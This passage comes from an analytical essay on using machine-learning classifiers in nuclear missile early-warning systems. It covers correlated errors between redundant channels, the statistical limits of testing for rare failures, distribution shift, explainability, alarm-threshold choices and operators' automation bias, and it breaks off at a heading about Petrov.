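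This result probably applies to warning satellites better than most results do, although it comes from a single scene. If a cloud and a faint plume look the same at every wavelength the satellite measures, a second classifier using the same data won't tell them apart, but a radar might, because it measures something else.

Studies of language models cover many more models but are less like missile warning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. These rates don't measure how often both models are wrong, which the formula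 needs. If two warning channels both mistake a harmless event for an attack, they have given the same wrong answer by definition.

Kim and colleagues found that models share more errors as they become more accurate, even after allowing for the company and, in the larger set, the basic design behind each model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that question difficulty explains little of it. If classifiers for satellites and radars behaved similarly, *r* would rise as *p* fell, and the pair of learned classifiers would gain less than its lower error rate suggests.

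Two studies measured correlations between models directly. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares 17 models that answer questions about images and estimates that together they are worth fewer than three independent voters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors was several times the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters.

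| Study | What the models had in common | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Same forecasting questions | 0.77 on average |
| Gottschalk and colleagues | Same training images | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Same images and questions, same model family | 0.67 on average |
| Gottschalk and colleagues | Same kind of images, but separate training sets | 0.57 to 0.66 |
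| *Hidden Clones* | Same images and questions, different model families | 0.53 on average |
| Gottschalk and colleagues | Same digit from different angles | About 0.25 |

Even the lowest figure, 0.25, is 25 times the break-even correlation in the example. At that correlation, two learned channels would match two independent old ones only if each learned channel erred on no more than four harmless events in a million. Each would have to be 250 times better than an old channel, rather than ten times better.

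These figures should not be used in the formula as estimates for missile warning. The language models were trained on much of the same text, while infrared and radar recordings have little in common. Gottschalk and colleagues' networks also misclassified roughly 10 to 35 per cent of images, a far higher error rate than that of the channels in the example, and the correlation could be quite different for very rare errors. However, the studies show that different designs, companies and training sets are not enough to make errors independent, so anyone who assumes that learned channels are independent needs evidence from those channels.

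### Chinese research on fused verdicts

China may be an example of the critics' concern about a single fused verdict. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Jamestown Foundation, April 2026), Richter and Tom argue that China probably does not require two kinds of sensor to agree before a nuclear counterstrike. China has both kinds, so it could adopt such a rule.

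Richter and Tom's main evidence is a handful of technical papers. Researchers with links to the Chinese military, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have designed programs that combine measurements from several sensors to recognise a ballistic missile. Richter and Tom argue that combining measurements can make it hard to trace a detection back to a particular sensor. Under the pressure of an attack, operators might trust a high-confidence combined assessment instead of waiting for two separate ones.

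They also point to signs that the Chinese military puts speed first. An analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, published in 2018, found that the writers worried mainly about missed threats, while American analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, the director of an office at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. Chinese researchers do study false alarms, but mostly as a technical problem, and some expect AI to help tell real attacks from false ones.

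This evidence shows what some Chinese researchers want to build, but not what officers do when a warning arrives. Richter and Tom cite no operating procedure, exercise or description of what a command centre displays. The fusion papers date from 2017 to 2022. Programs that recognise missiles are also useful for missile defence, and Americans are working on fusion too, while their official procedures still call for two kinds of sensor. Chinese papers on fusion would therefore be likely whether or not China had a similar two-sensor rule.

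Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion does not rule out separate confirmation and that nobody can judge China's practice with high confidence. They name three kinds of evidence that would suggest China does use separate confirmation: signs that fused results only advise officers, separate assessments for each type of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms by Chinese leaders. They found little of this in Chinese journals and public discussion. But a secret procedure might not appear in those sources, so this is only weak evidence that China lacks one.

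Their concern applies to any country whose fusion program does not also show officers a separate verdict from each sensor.

### Shared faults in the old system

Advocates of machine learning can object that the example compares learned channels with a pair of fully independent channels, which never existed. The 1980 chip fault affected several displays, and several ordinary programs can contain the same mistake. Some harmless events also look like an attack to both kinds of sensor. A research rocket produces a plume and a radar echo, so both channels may mistake it for a missile even if their software has nothing in common.

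The next table uses the same error rates as the example, one in 1,000 for old channels and one in 10,000 for learned ones, but assumes that the old channels also share errors.

| Correlation between old channels | Errors by both old channels, per million harmless events | Correlation at which the learned pair is no better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 101 | None, the learned pair is always better |

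If the old channels had a correlation of only 0.01, the learned pair with a correlation of 0.1 would be slightly better, with 10 shared errors per million instead of 11. When the correlation *r* is much larger than each channel's error rate *p*, the chance of a shared error is roughly *r* times *p*, so a tenfold drop in each channel's errors offsets a tenfold rise in correlation. Critics therefore have to show that machine learning would raise the correlation by a larger factor than it reduced the errors. Nobody has published either correlation for a real warning system.

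Engineers could in principle measure the correlation by running both channels on the same recorded events and counting the errors that coincide, but there would be very few. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the learned pair was no worse than the independent old pair, they would need about three million harmless events without one shared error, or 38 years of data at 6,500 events a month. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently.

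Engineers could collect errors faster by lowering the cut-off scores so that each channel gives more false reports, but the correlation between the channels' errors might differ at the stricter setting. In Gottschalk and colleagues' tests, the errors of two networks coincided almost perfectly on the images they classified with most confidence, and much less on doubtful ones. If warning classifiers behaved the same way, a test full of doubtful cases would underestimate the correlation among the confident errors that matter most. A test at a low cut-off can therefore reveal that two channels share too many errors, but can't prove that a pair is independent enough.

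The advocates' most practical answer to shared errors is to use a separate model for each sensor, so that the physical differences between infrared and radar limit those errors. Separate training data helps further. Training networks to avoid each other's errors seems less promising. When Gottschalk and colleagues applied this method most strongly, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent. A weaker version improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

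Engineers could also improve only one channel, pairing a learned satellite classifier with a radar that keeps its hand-written rules. If their errors were independent, both channels in the example would err together once in ten million harmless events, a tenth as often as the old pair. The radar would give as many false reports as before, but mistakes in the satellite's training data would not affect its rules. Engineers would still need to check that the errors were independent, since both channels could misclassify the same real rocket.

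### What a reviewer should inspect

A reviewer should start by tracing each sensor's data from the detector to the officer's screen. Any computer, clock, message format or model that both sensors rely on could cause a shared error. The reviewer should also check whether officers can see a separate verdict from each sensor, and whether the program calculates it before or after combining the data. Separate verdicts offer little protection if both come from the model that combines the data.

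Development records should show who labelled the training events and whether the radar's labels depended on satellite reports. They should also identify every simulator, because two suppliers may have used the same government model of a foreign missile. Separate update schedules would let crews run a new version on one channel while the other stayed unchanged, and the unchanged channel might expose a fault in the new version.

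The developers should then run both channels on the same harmless events and report four counts: events both channels got right, events only the satellite channel got wrong, events only the radar channel got wrong, and events both got wrong. A reviewer can use these counts to calculate how correlated the errors are, both overall and under specific conditions, such as satellite launches, solar glare or maintenance. The developers should also run this test on the old channels. Otherwise the comparison will assume that the old channels' errors were independent, which they may not have been.

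Published measures can help, but some suit rare errors poorly. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested combinations of models and cameras in a driving simulator. One of their measures is the average share of objects that at least one detector gets right. This is an upper limit on what combining the detectors can achieve, because no voting rule can correct an error they all make. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) instead measures how much of the improvement expected from independence actually occurs. By that measure, the learned pair with a correlation of 0.1 would score 90 per cent, because requiring agreement cuts false reports from 100 to 10 per million. But those 10 shared errors are a thousand times the number that independent channels would make, so a reviewer should ask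 for the counts as well as the score.

Finally, the developers can introduce faults on purpose, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* does with a toolkit for cars. They could delay the satellite's data by ten seconds, shift its calibration or feed simulated missiles into one computer, then record which verdicts change. If a fault in the satellite's data changes the supposedly separate radar verdict, the two channels are not independent. Testers don't have to wait years for a rare error, but they can find only the kinds of fault they think to introduce.

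## Testing and explaining a classifier that rarely fails

A classifier good enough for missile warning would make serious errors so rarely that a test of ordinary length would probably contain none. But a classifier with a perfect score on such a test might still have an error rate far too high for a system that could start a nuclear war. When the first serious error occurred, engineers would have to find its cause, which is harder with a neural network than with a set of thresholds.

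### What an error-free test proves

Suppose a classifier gets a share *p* of events wrong and each event is an independent trial. The chance that it gets through *N* events without an error is:

chance of no errors = (1 − p)ᴺ

If *p* is high, a long run without errors would take extraordinary luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they can't reject is the one for which the formula gives 0.05. For small *p*, (1 − p)ᴺ is almost equal to e⁻ᵖᴺ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *p* times *N* must be about 3. This gives the rule of three:

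upper limit on the error rate, with 95 per cent confidence ≈ 3 ÷ N

The rule also works with years in place of events. To support a claim of less than one false attack report a century, or 0.01 a year, a system would have to run for 300 years without a false report. One false report during the test would raise that to about 474 years.

| Test completed without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
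|---|---|
| 1 year of operation | 3 false attack reports a year |
| 10 years of operation | 1 false attack report every 3.3 years |
| 300 years of operation | 1 false attack report a century |
| 1,000 simulated attacks | 0.3% of attacks missed |

These limits assume independent trials. Suppose the 1,000 simulated attacks use only ten types of missile, and whether the classifier detects an attack depends almost entirely on the type. The test then amounts to about ten trials, and ten successes are consistent with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to calculate cautious limits when trials may not be independent, but no calculation can replace testing on the types of missile that the simulations left out.

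Engineers in other fields have also struggled to show through testing that a system rarely fails. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, though its drafters acknowledge that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. For self-driving cars, *CUBICS* (2026) says that proving catastrophic failures are rare would take an impractical number of miles.

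### Replay, simulation, deliberate faults and silent running

Engineers can avoid some of the waiting by running the classifier on old recordings that weren't used to train it. At 6,500 events a month, ten years of recordings contain 780,000 events, which a computer might process in days. The test provides no stronger evidence than ten years in service would, so even an error-free result is consistent with a false attack report every 3.3 years.

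An overall error rate can also hide a dangerous situation, so *CUBICS* estimates the probability of failure separately for each kind of situation. If low sunlight on high cloud accounts for 1 per cent of the archive, or 7,800 events, an error-free replay shows only that the error rate in that situation is below about one in 2,600.

A simulator can generate any number of attacks, but they all share its assumptions. If the classifier detects every one of a million simulated missiles, its miss rate is probably below three in a million for missiles that behave like the simulated ones. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the real missile behaves quite differently, running more simulations will not reduce that chance.

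Engineers can introduce faults on purpose to test a single classifier as well as the independence of two channels. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, gives an example in which a technical fault cuts a headquarters off from several warning sensors and an early warning program flags the loss of contact as a likely attack. Engineers could cut those links in a test to see whether the classifier makes the same mistake. They would learn how it responds to that fault, but not how often the fault will occur in service.

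In shadow mode, the classifier receives live data alongside the old system, and engineers record its outputs without showing them to crews. This tests the classifier with current sensors and weather and the delays of the real network. It also makes false reports easy to recognise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain why false alarms are hard to recognise in a self-driving car. If a safety monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, engineers must work out what would have happened without braking. A classifier in shadow mode does not affect events, and a false report of an ICBM attack would prove false within about half an hour, when no warheads arrived. Misses are harder to discover, because if both the old software and the classifier overlook a small launch, the log will contain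 no record of it.

The log should record false alarms and misses separately. Salako and Muhammad find that records showing only that a failure occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Their example has 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. If 50 of those decisions had concerned real launches, the classifier would have raised false alarms for 0.004 per cent of harmless events but missed 4 per cent of launches. A log that listed only four errors would give an error rate of 0.008 per cent and hide the more serious problem of missed launches.

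### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

Retraining produces a different program. If the Space Force retrained a classifier every year to add new missiles, no version would run silently for more than a year, and one error-free year is still consistent with a rate of three false attack reports a year. Engineers could replay the archive for each new version, but its live record would start from zero.

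*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI models that predict how their surroundings will change, warns that a successful update is not evidence that the model is still safe. It recommends testing each change on a fixed set of scenarios, releasing it gradually and keeping an earlier version to return to. These precautions are sensible, but the fixed set becomes less useful if engineers keep adjusting the classifier until it passes, because the scenarios then in effect become training data.

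Assessors can still use some of the old evidence. According to *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020), engineers have long used the failure records of older mechanical systems to assess new ones, but software makes this harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much such evidence might be worth for a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, then under the paper's other assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter trials can replace only about 120 summer trials, and each further winter trial adds less.

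Only the season changes in that example, while the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list retraining among the changes that raise the same question, but leave changes to the system itself for later work. Old evidence could be worth even less after retraining, because an assessor who can't see how the classifier reaches its decisions has little basis for being 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse.

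*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes a more direct solution, a way of updating a model that guarantees in advance that the model will still meet a stated specification. This could ensure that an updated classifier still rejects the glints it rejected before. But the guarantee covers only the specification, which can't include clutter that nobody has foreseen.

A brightness threshold is easier to retest after a change than a retrained classifier. If an engineer raises a single threshold, the system reports only signals it would have reported before. A test that found no false alarms at the old level therefore remains valid, and the engineer has to retest only for missed launches. Raising a learned classifier's cut-off has the same effect, but retraining can change how it classifies any signal.

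### How accuracy falls when conditions change

A classifier can also get worse without any change to its software when the data it receives in use differ from its training data, a problem called distribution shift. McDonnell and colleagues point out that most data for training nuclear systems come from peacetime, while crises and wars are rare and tend to differ from one another. New satellites are another source of shift. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection*, report that programs for finding small infrared targets are highly sensitive to sensor type and viewing conditions.

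Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured a severe case with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained neural networks on images of simpler scenes and tested them on images of more cluttered ones. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

| What the network saw in training and testing | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
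|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only, vehicle blanked out | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only, background blanked out | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In familiar scenes, a network could identify three-quarters of the vehicles from the background alone. In new scenes, the background misled the network, and it did better when shown only the vehicle. A network first trained on about 180,000 other radar images did no better, with 16.8 per cent accuracy on whole images in new scenes. A missile classifier could similarly learn the terrain around launch sites instead of the plume, since many recorded launches come from a limited number of test sites and space centres.

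Shaya also varied the angle from which the radar looked down. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Adding examples of some vehicle types at the test angle lowered accuracy on the others. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those others fell from 22.4 to 9.0 per cent, and the network assigned 89.5 per cent of their images to types with examples at the test angle. For the same reason, a classifier might mistake a rare missile for a space launch if its training data from a new satellite included many space launches but no examples of that missile.

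Telling 40 vehicles apart is harder than telling a launch from a cloud, so a missile classifier might lose much less accuracy. Tests on small infrared targets are closer to missile warning and more favourable to machine learning. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six hand-designed detectors with existing neural networks on three sets of images. The networks were tested on each set after training only on the other two. The table gives the median results for the hand-designed detectors and 16 of the networks.

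| Test images | Targets detected, hand-designed | Targets detected, networks | False alarms per million pixels, hand-designed | False alarms per million pixels, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA-SIRST | 87% | 95% | 70 | 14 |
| NUDT-SIRST | 71% | 78% | 161 | 47 |
| IRSTD-1K | 74% | 86% | 174 | 100 |

The networks detected more targets than the hand-designed detectors, with fewer false alarms, on all three unfamiliar sets. Fu and colleagues describe the hand-designed detectors as insensitive to distribution shift, but those detectors performed too poorly overall for this to help much. The comparison probably overstates the networks' advantage, because each detector worked on single images and a real warning system also checks movement. Training data also mattered a great deal. On the same IRSTD-1K images, one network produced 123 false alarms per million pixels after training on one set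 and 67 after training on another. Fu and colleagues also modified that network to cope better with new conditions. When it trained on both sets, the changes cut its false alarms from 112 to 42 per million pixels and slightly raised detection.

Crews can sometimes tell that conditions have changed before the classifier makes an error. Shaya suggests calculating how far the viewing angle is from the nearest training example and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A warning centre could apply the same rule to the Sun's angle, the satellite model and the launch region, all of which it knows. Software can also look for less obvious shifts. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested three open-source tools on aerial images and found that they differed in what they detected and how long they took. In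 missile warning, a tool that reported a shift only after a few hundred unusual images would be too late to help with the first one.

### Tracing an error to its cause

Suppose threshold software reports a launch because a reading of 520 exceeded a level of 500. An engineer can find in the log the local average and variation the software used to calculate that level. A weather satellite's picture shows a thunderhead much brighter than the clouds around it. The engineer now knows which step failed, can change it, and can calculate which faint launches the software would then miss.

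An engineer can repeat a neural network's calculation exactly, down to every intermediate number. But Lin explains that what a network has learned is stored in a vast number of parameters, which people generally can't translate into rules they understand. Critics call this opacity. The engineer therefore has to experiment, changing the input to see how the classification changes.

Several methods can help show which parts of an image influenced a classifier's verdict. Masking blanks out part of the image to see whether the verdict changes. Grad-CAM highlights the parts that most influenced the verdict, and Shapley values divide the credit among the parts by comparing many combinations of them. Researchers have tried all three on an older collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, and Shaya reviews the results. Using Grad-CAM, Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6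 per cent accuracy relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. When Belloni and colleagues blanked out the background in images shown to a trained network, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent.

These methods therefore revealed a serious weakness that an excellent test score had hidden, but their exact figures are less reliable. An image with a blank background is unlike any the network trained on, so the blanking itself may have caused part of the fall to 33 per cent. New networks that Shaya trained on images with blank backgrounds reached 98.5 per cent.

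Lin argues that machine learning by itself offers only correlations and can never explain why it reached a conclusion. Masking provides some causal evidence, because the engineer changes one part of the input and observes the effect on the network's output. However, it does not explain why the underlying pattern exists. Researchers have known since 2004 that the vehicles in the military collection can be identified from the image backgrounds, but the details of how the images were collected, which might explain the connection, are still not public.

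After a false alarm, an image highlighting the pixels that most influenced the network might show that it had responded to the edge of a cloud, which the engineer would probably have guessed already. The image wouldn't show why this edge looked like a plume when thousands of others had not, or which clouds would cause the next false alarm. To find out, the engineer could make many small changes to the recording and look for the one that reverses the classification, which might take days. The usual fix is to add similar examples to the training data and retrain, but the earlier test results are then weaker evidence of how the network will perform.

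### Readable models, confidence scores and displays

Engineers can respond to critics by using learned models that people can read. A program can learn a short list of yes-or-no questions, or a weighted sum of a few measurements, and an engineer can check each step. Such models may be somewhat less accurate, as in the NASA meteor project, though a hand-written rule for recognising gamma-ray bursts did almost as well as a random forest. A readable model is likely to do best when engineers already know which measurements matter, and they know a good deal about this for rocket plumes.

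Another reply is to have the program give calibrated confidence scores. A program is well calibrated if, of the events it rates as 90 per cent likely to be launches, 90 per cent really are launches. Crews could then treat doubtful cases with more care without knowing how the program works. But by the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 events with a score of 99.99 per cent, and no errors among them, to confirm that the score is justified.

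Calibration can also fail when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test for this in models that interpret satellite images. The test adds artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the images, and the cloud covers from about 20 per cent to all of the image. A launch classifier should become less confident as the view gets worse. Developers could check this before the classifier entered service, though artificial cloud only approximates real cloud.

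Changing the display is a simpler safeguard. In 1983, according to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov faced a red screen that flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system gave the report its highest level of confidence. The satellite had measured only bright infrared light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display reading "flash" would have been more transparent and reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. The operator would then need extra time to interpret the flash.

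A badly designed machine-learning system would make warnings harder to check. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who used to check each warning against the sensor's settings and raw data. New software has cut off access to the raw data, and the sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and report. Machine learning doesn't require cutting off that access. A display could show the source's brightness over time, its estimated height and path, and its angle to the Sun beside the classifier's score. These quantities come from the sensors and geometry, so crews could read them even if nobody could explain the score. Studying them for all of the roughly 217 events a day would use up the time the classifier had saved, so the full display makes most sense for events that the classifier rates as possible launches.

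### How much readable rules make up for

The same statistical limit applies to threshold systems. No one has run one for 300 years either, and engineers have changed the existing systems many times. Since the Thule alarm of 1960, no country has launched nuclear weapons because of a false warning. By the rule of three, 66 years without such a launch is still consistent with a rate as high as one every 22 years.

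In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for independent reviews of nuclear systems that use AI. Williams writes that past reviewers could assume engineers were able to test and validate a technology adequately, and that this may no longer be true. But testing alone was never adequate for errors that must occur less than once a century. Reviewers also had to rely on understanding how the system worked, and they can understand much less of how a neural network works.

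Engineers can read a program's rules and still fail to foresee their effects. The Soviet designers could read their own software in 1983 but had not anticipated the reflections. Horowitz and colleagues consider error-free software unrealistic outside very narrow applications, and cite a 2007 software fault that made eight American F-22 fighters lose navigation and some communications as they crossed the international date line. Readable rules help mainly after the first failure, when engineers can find the faulty step and correct it without disturbing the rest, but in nuclear warning that first failure may already be too dangerous.

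Short rules based on physics are more valuable because a reviewer can rule out some errors without any trials. For example, a rule could require two satellites to measure the source climbing through 30 kilometres before the system reports an attack. A sunlit storm cloud cannot meet that condition, however bright it is, even if nobody understands why the classifier flagged it. Engineers would have to verify only the height measurement and the few lines of code that apply the rule. They could place this check after a neural network and keep most of the network's accuracy, but it would add a short delay and miss launches that only one satellite can see. The check would have stopped a false alarm like the one in 1983, but not the one in 1995, because the Norwegian research rocket climbed through 30 kilometres.

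## Whether fewer false alarms mean fewer mistaken launches

Even if a classifier passed every test and false alarms became rarer, it would have dealt with only part of the danger. The outcome to prevent is a leader firing nuclear weapons at a country that has not attacked, and that also depends on what people do with a warning. The expected number of such launches in a year is:

mistaken launches = false alarms that reach decision-makers × chance that they believe one × chance that they act on one they believe

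Engineers can reduce the first factor. Crews, commanders and leaders determine the other two, and they may behave differently once they know the system has improved.

Suppose a false alarm reaches a president once every ten years, the president believes 1 per cent of these alarms, and a president who believes one launches in 10 per cent of cases. That gives one mistaken launch in 10,000 years. A classifier that removes 80 per cent of the alarms reduces the rate to one in 50,000 years. But if the president then believes 2 per cent of the remaining alarms and launches in 25 per cent of those cases, each alarm is five times as likely to cause a launch, and the rate returns to one in 10,000 years.

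The historical record is too small to show such a rise. None of the eight false alarms compared earlier led to a launch. Even if all eight had reached a leader, the chance of a leader believing and acting on any one of them could still be as high as 31 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence.

The average chance that leaders believe a false alarm can also rise without anyone becoming more trusting. Suppose nine out of ten false alarms are odd enough that leaders would believe each with a probability of only 1 per cent, while the tenth is realistic enough that they would believe it half the time. If the classifier removes eight of the odd ones, the number of alarms falls by 80 per cent, but the expected number of believed alarms falls by only 14 per cent, from 0.59 to 0.51. An advocate of the classifier therefore has to show that it removes convincing alarms.

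### Where commanders set the alarm level

A better detector produces fewer false alarms only if the people who set its alarm level use the improvement for that purpose. They could instead use it to miss fewer launches or to report sooner.

A hypothetical detector gives each event a score. The scores of harmless events follow a bell curve, and launches score four standard deviations higher on average. With the alarm threshold set three standard deviations above the harmless average, the system misses 16 per cent of launches and raises false alarms for 13.5 of every 10,000 harmless events. In this example, adding a classifier widens the gap between the two averages to five standard deviations.

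| Use of the improvement | Alarm level | False alarms per 10,000 harmless events | Launches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 3 | 13.5 | 16% |
| Only fewer false alarms | 4 | 0.3 | 16% |
| Both errors weighed as before | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.5% |
| Only fewer misses | 3 | 13.5 | 2.3% |
| Even fewer misses | 2.5 | 62 | 0.6% |

When the better detector has the same detection probability as the old one, false alarms fall by a factor of about 43. With the same alarm threshold they do not fall, and with a lower threshold they more than quadruple.

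The middle row comes from a standard result in decision theory. A commander who wants the least expected harm should have the system report an event whenever its likelihood ratio exceeds this value:

harmless events per real launch × harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a missed launch

The old alarm level corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 55. If the commander's view of the harms of false alarms and misses stays the same, the better detector should also report at a ratio of 55, which puts its alarm level at 3.3. False alarms then fall by 64 per cent, far less than the 98 per cent that was available. The reduction is smaller because the commander has used part of the improvement to reduce misses, which also do harm, and not because anyone has become careless.

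A third way to use the better detector is to report launches sooner. If the noise in each scan is independent and the signal is steady, the gap between launches and harmless events grows with the square root of the number of scans. The better detector then needs only 64 per cent as many scans to match the old one's accuracy, so a report that took 50 seconds would take 32.

American commanders in theatres of war have good reasons to favour faster warnings and fewer misses. A false alarm there may send troops to a shelter for a few minutes, whereas a missed missile can kill them. The STRATCOM manual Hayes analysed reflects this. An operator who fails to release a report of a qualifying missile commits a "mission failure", while one who releases a false report must send a cancellation and correct it by voice. The manual's ten measures of performance for theatre warning are redacted, but the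 examples Hayes gives all concern time, such as how long a message takes to reach everyone on the network.

For warning of an attack on North America, STRATCOM says that "there is little room for error". One classifier could serve both this purpose and theatre warning, because it produces a score and each service could set its own cut-off. In a crisis, however, the two kinds of warning might not stay separate. Hayes fears that the global system could pass on and amplify events in one theatre within seconds or minutes. If a theatre commander had chosen to accept more false reports, more of them could then reach national leaders.

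China might also choose fewer misses. As evidence, Richter and Tom cite Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018), which reviewed Chinese technical writings. A country with a small arsenal has reason to worry about misses, since one undetected attack might destroy most of its weapons. But Saalman called the review preliminary, and the writings dealt with AI and autonomy in many kinds of military equipment, so they are weak evidence of where Chinese officers would set the alarm level of a warning system.

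More recent official texts express a similar view. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response and high alert for land-based missiles as necessary and barely mentions false alarms, according to Richter and Tom. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government listed early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is building, according to Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). Some Chinese writers do stress the risk of false alarms. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could reduce misjudgement by making early warning more reliable, and a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation.

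### What operators do with a more reliable machine

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), from the Washington research group CNAS, argues, as advocates do, that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, provided that people avoid automation bias. That is hard, because people are inclined to stop checking a machine as it becomes more reliable.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored instruments. People without an automated aid did better than those who had one that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it didn't report, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

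A later review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This supports the critics, because if a classifier removes most false alarms, crews will see it make fewer mistakes and may be less ready for the next one.

Falcone and colleagues argue that the rarity of attacks makes this worse. A warning system nearly always reports no attack and is nearly always right, so operators come to overestimate its accuracy. At 6,500 events a month, a program that answered "no attack" every time would be right 78,000 times in a peaceful year. Operators could not tell from those correct answers whether to believe the program on the day it reported an attack.

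The largest experiments on military tasks had more mixed results. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser, described as an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

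People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short course that made crews familiar with a classifier but didn't teach them how it fails might therefore make them rely on it more.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

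| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Adviser described as an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Adviser described as a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The cadets changed their minds less often than the public and paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the public hardly considered. Neither group treated the AI adviser very differently from the human one. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may help people trust machines the right amount.

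The result is encouraging, but it has several weaknesses as evidence about warning crews. The cadets were much better at the task than the public, so they needed advice less. They also took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022. Changing an answer is not always a mistake, since half the advice was meant to be right. The paper's summary tables also give rates about twice as high, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the figures. Most importantly, the advisers in the test were often wrong and enemy aircraft were common, whereas a warning crew would have an adviser that is almost always right and would be looking for something that has never happened.

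In other settings, psychologists have found that people searching for rare targets tend to miss a larger share of them than people searching for common ones. People also tend to ignore alarms that are often false, and many respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved right, a habit called probability matching.

Probability matching, which here means believing alarms as often as alarms are true, could cancel nearly all the benefit of a classifier. An 80 per cent cut in false alarms would lower the Space Force's ratio from 1,200 false alarms per real event to 240. Operators who matched probabilities and had no other information would believe one alarm in 1,201 before the cut and one in 241 after it. This roughly fivefold rise in belief would offset the fall in false alarms, so they would still believe about one false alarm for every real event.

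Real crews can also look at the track, telephone another site or wait for the radar, and these checks are no less informative when false alarms are rarer. Having fewer false alarms also gives a crew more time to check each one. The cancellation is therefore an extreme case, but it shows why developers should measure how often crews accept false alarms with and without the classifier, as well as how many alarms it removes. They could do this by inserting simulated false alarms into exercises, which would also give crews practice at doubting the classifier.

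### What Petrov's doubts rested on

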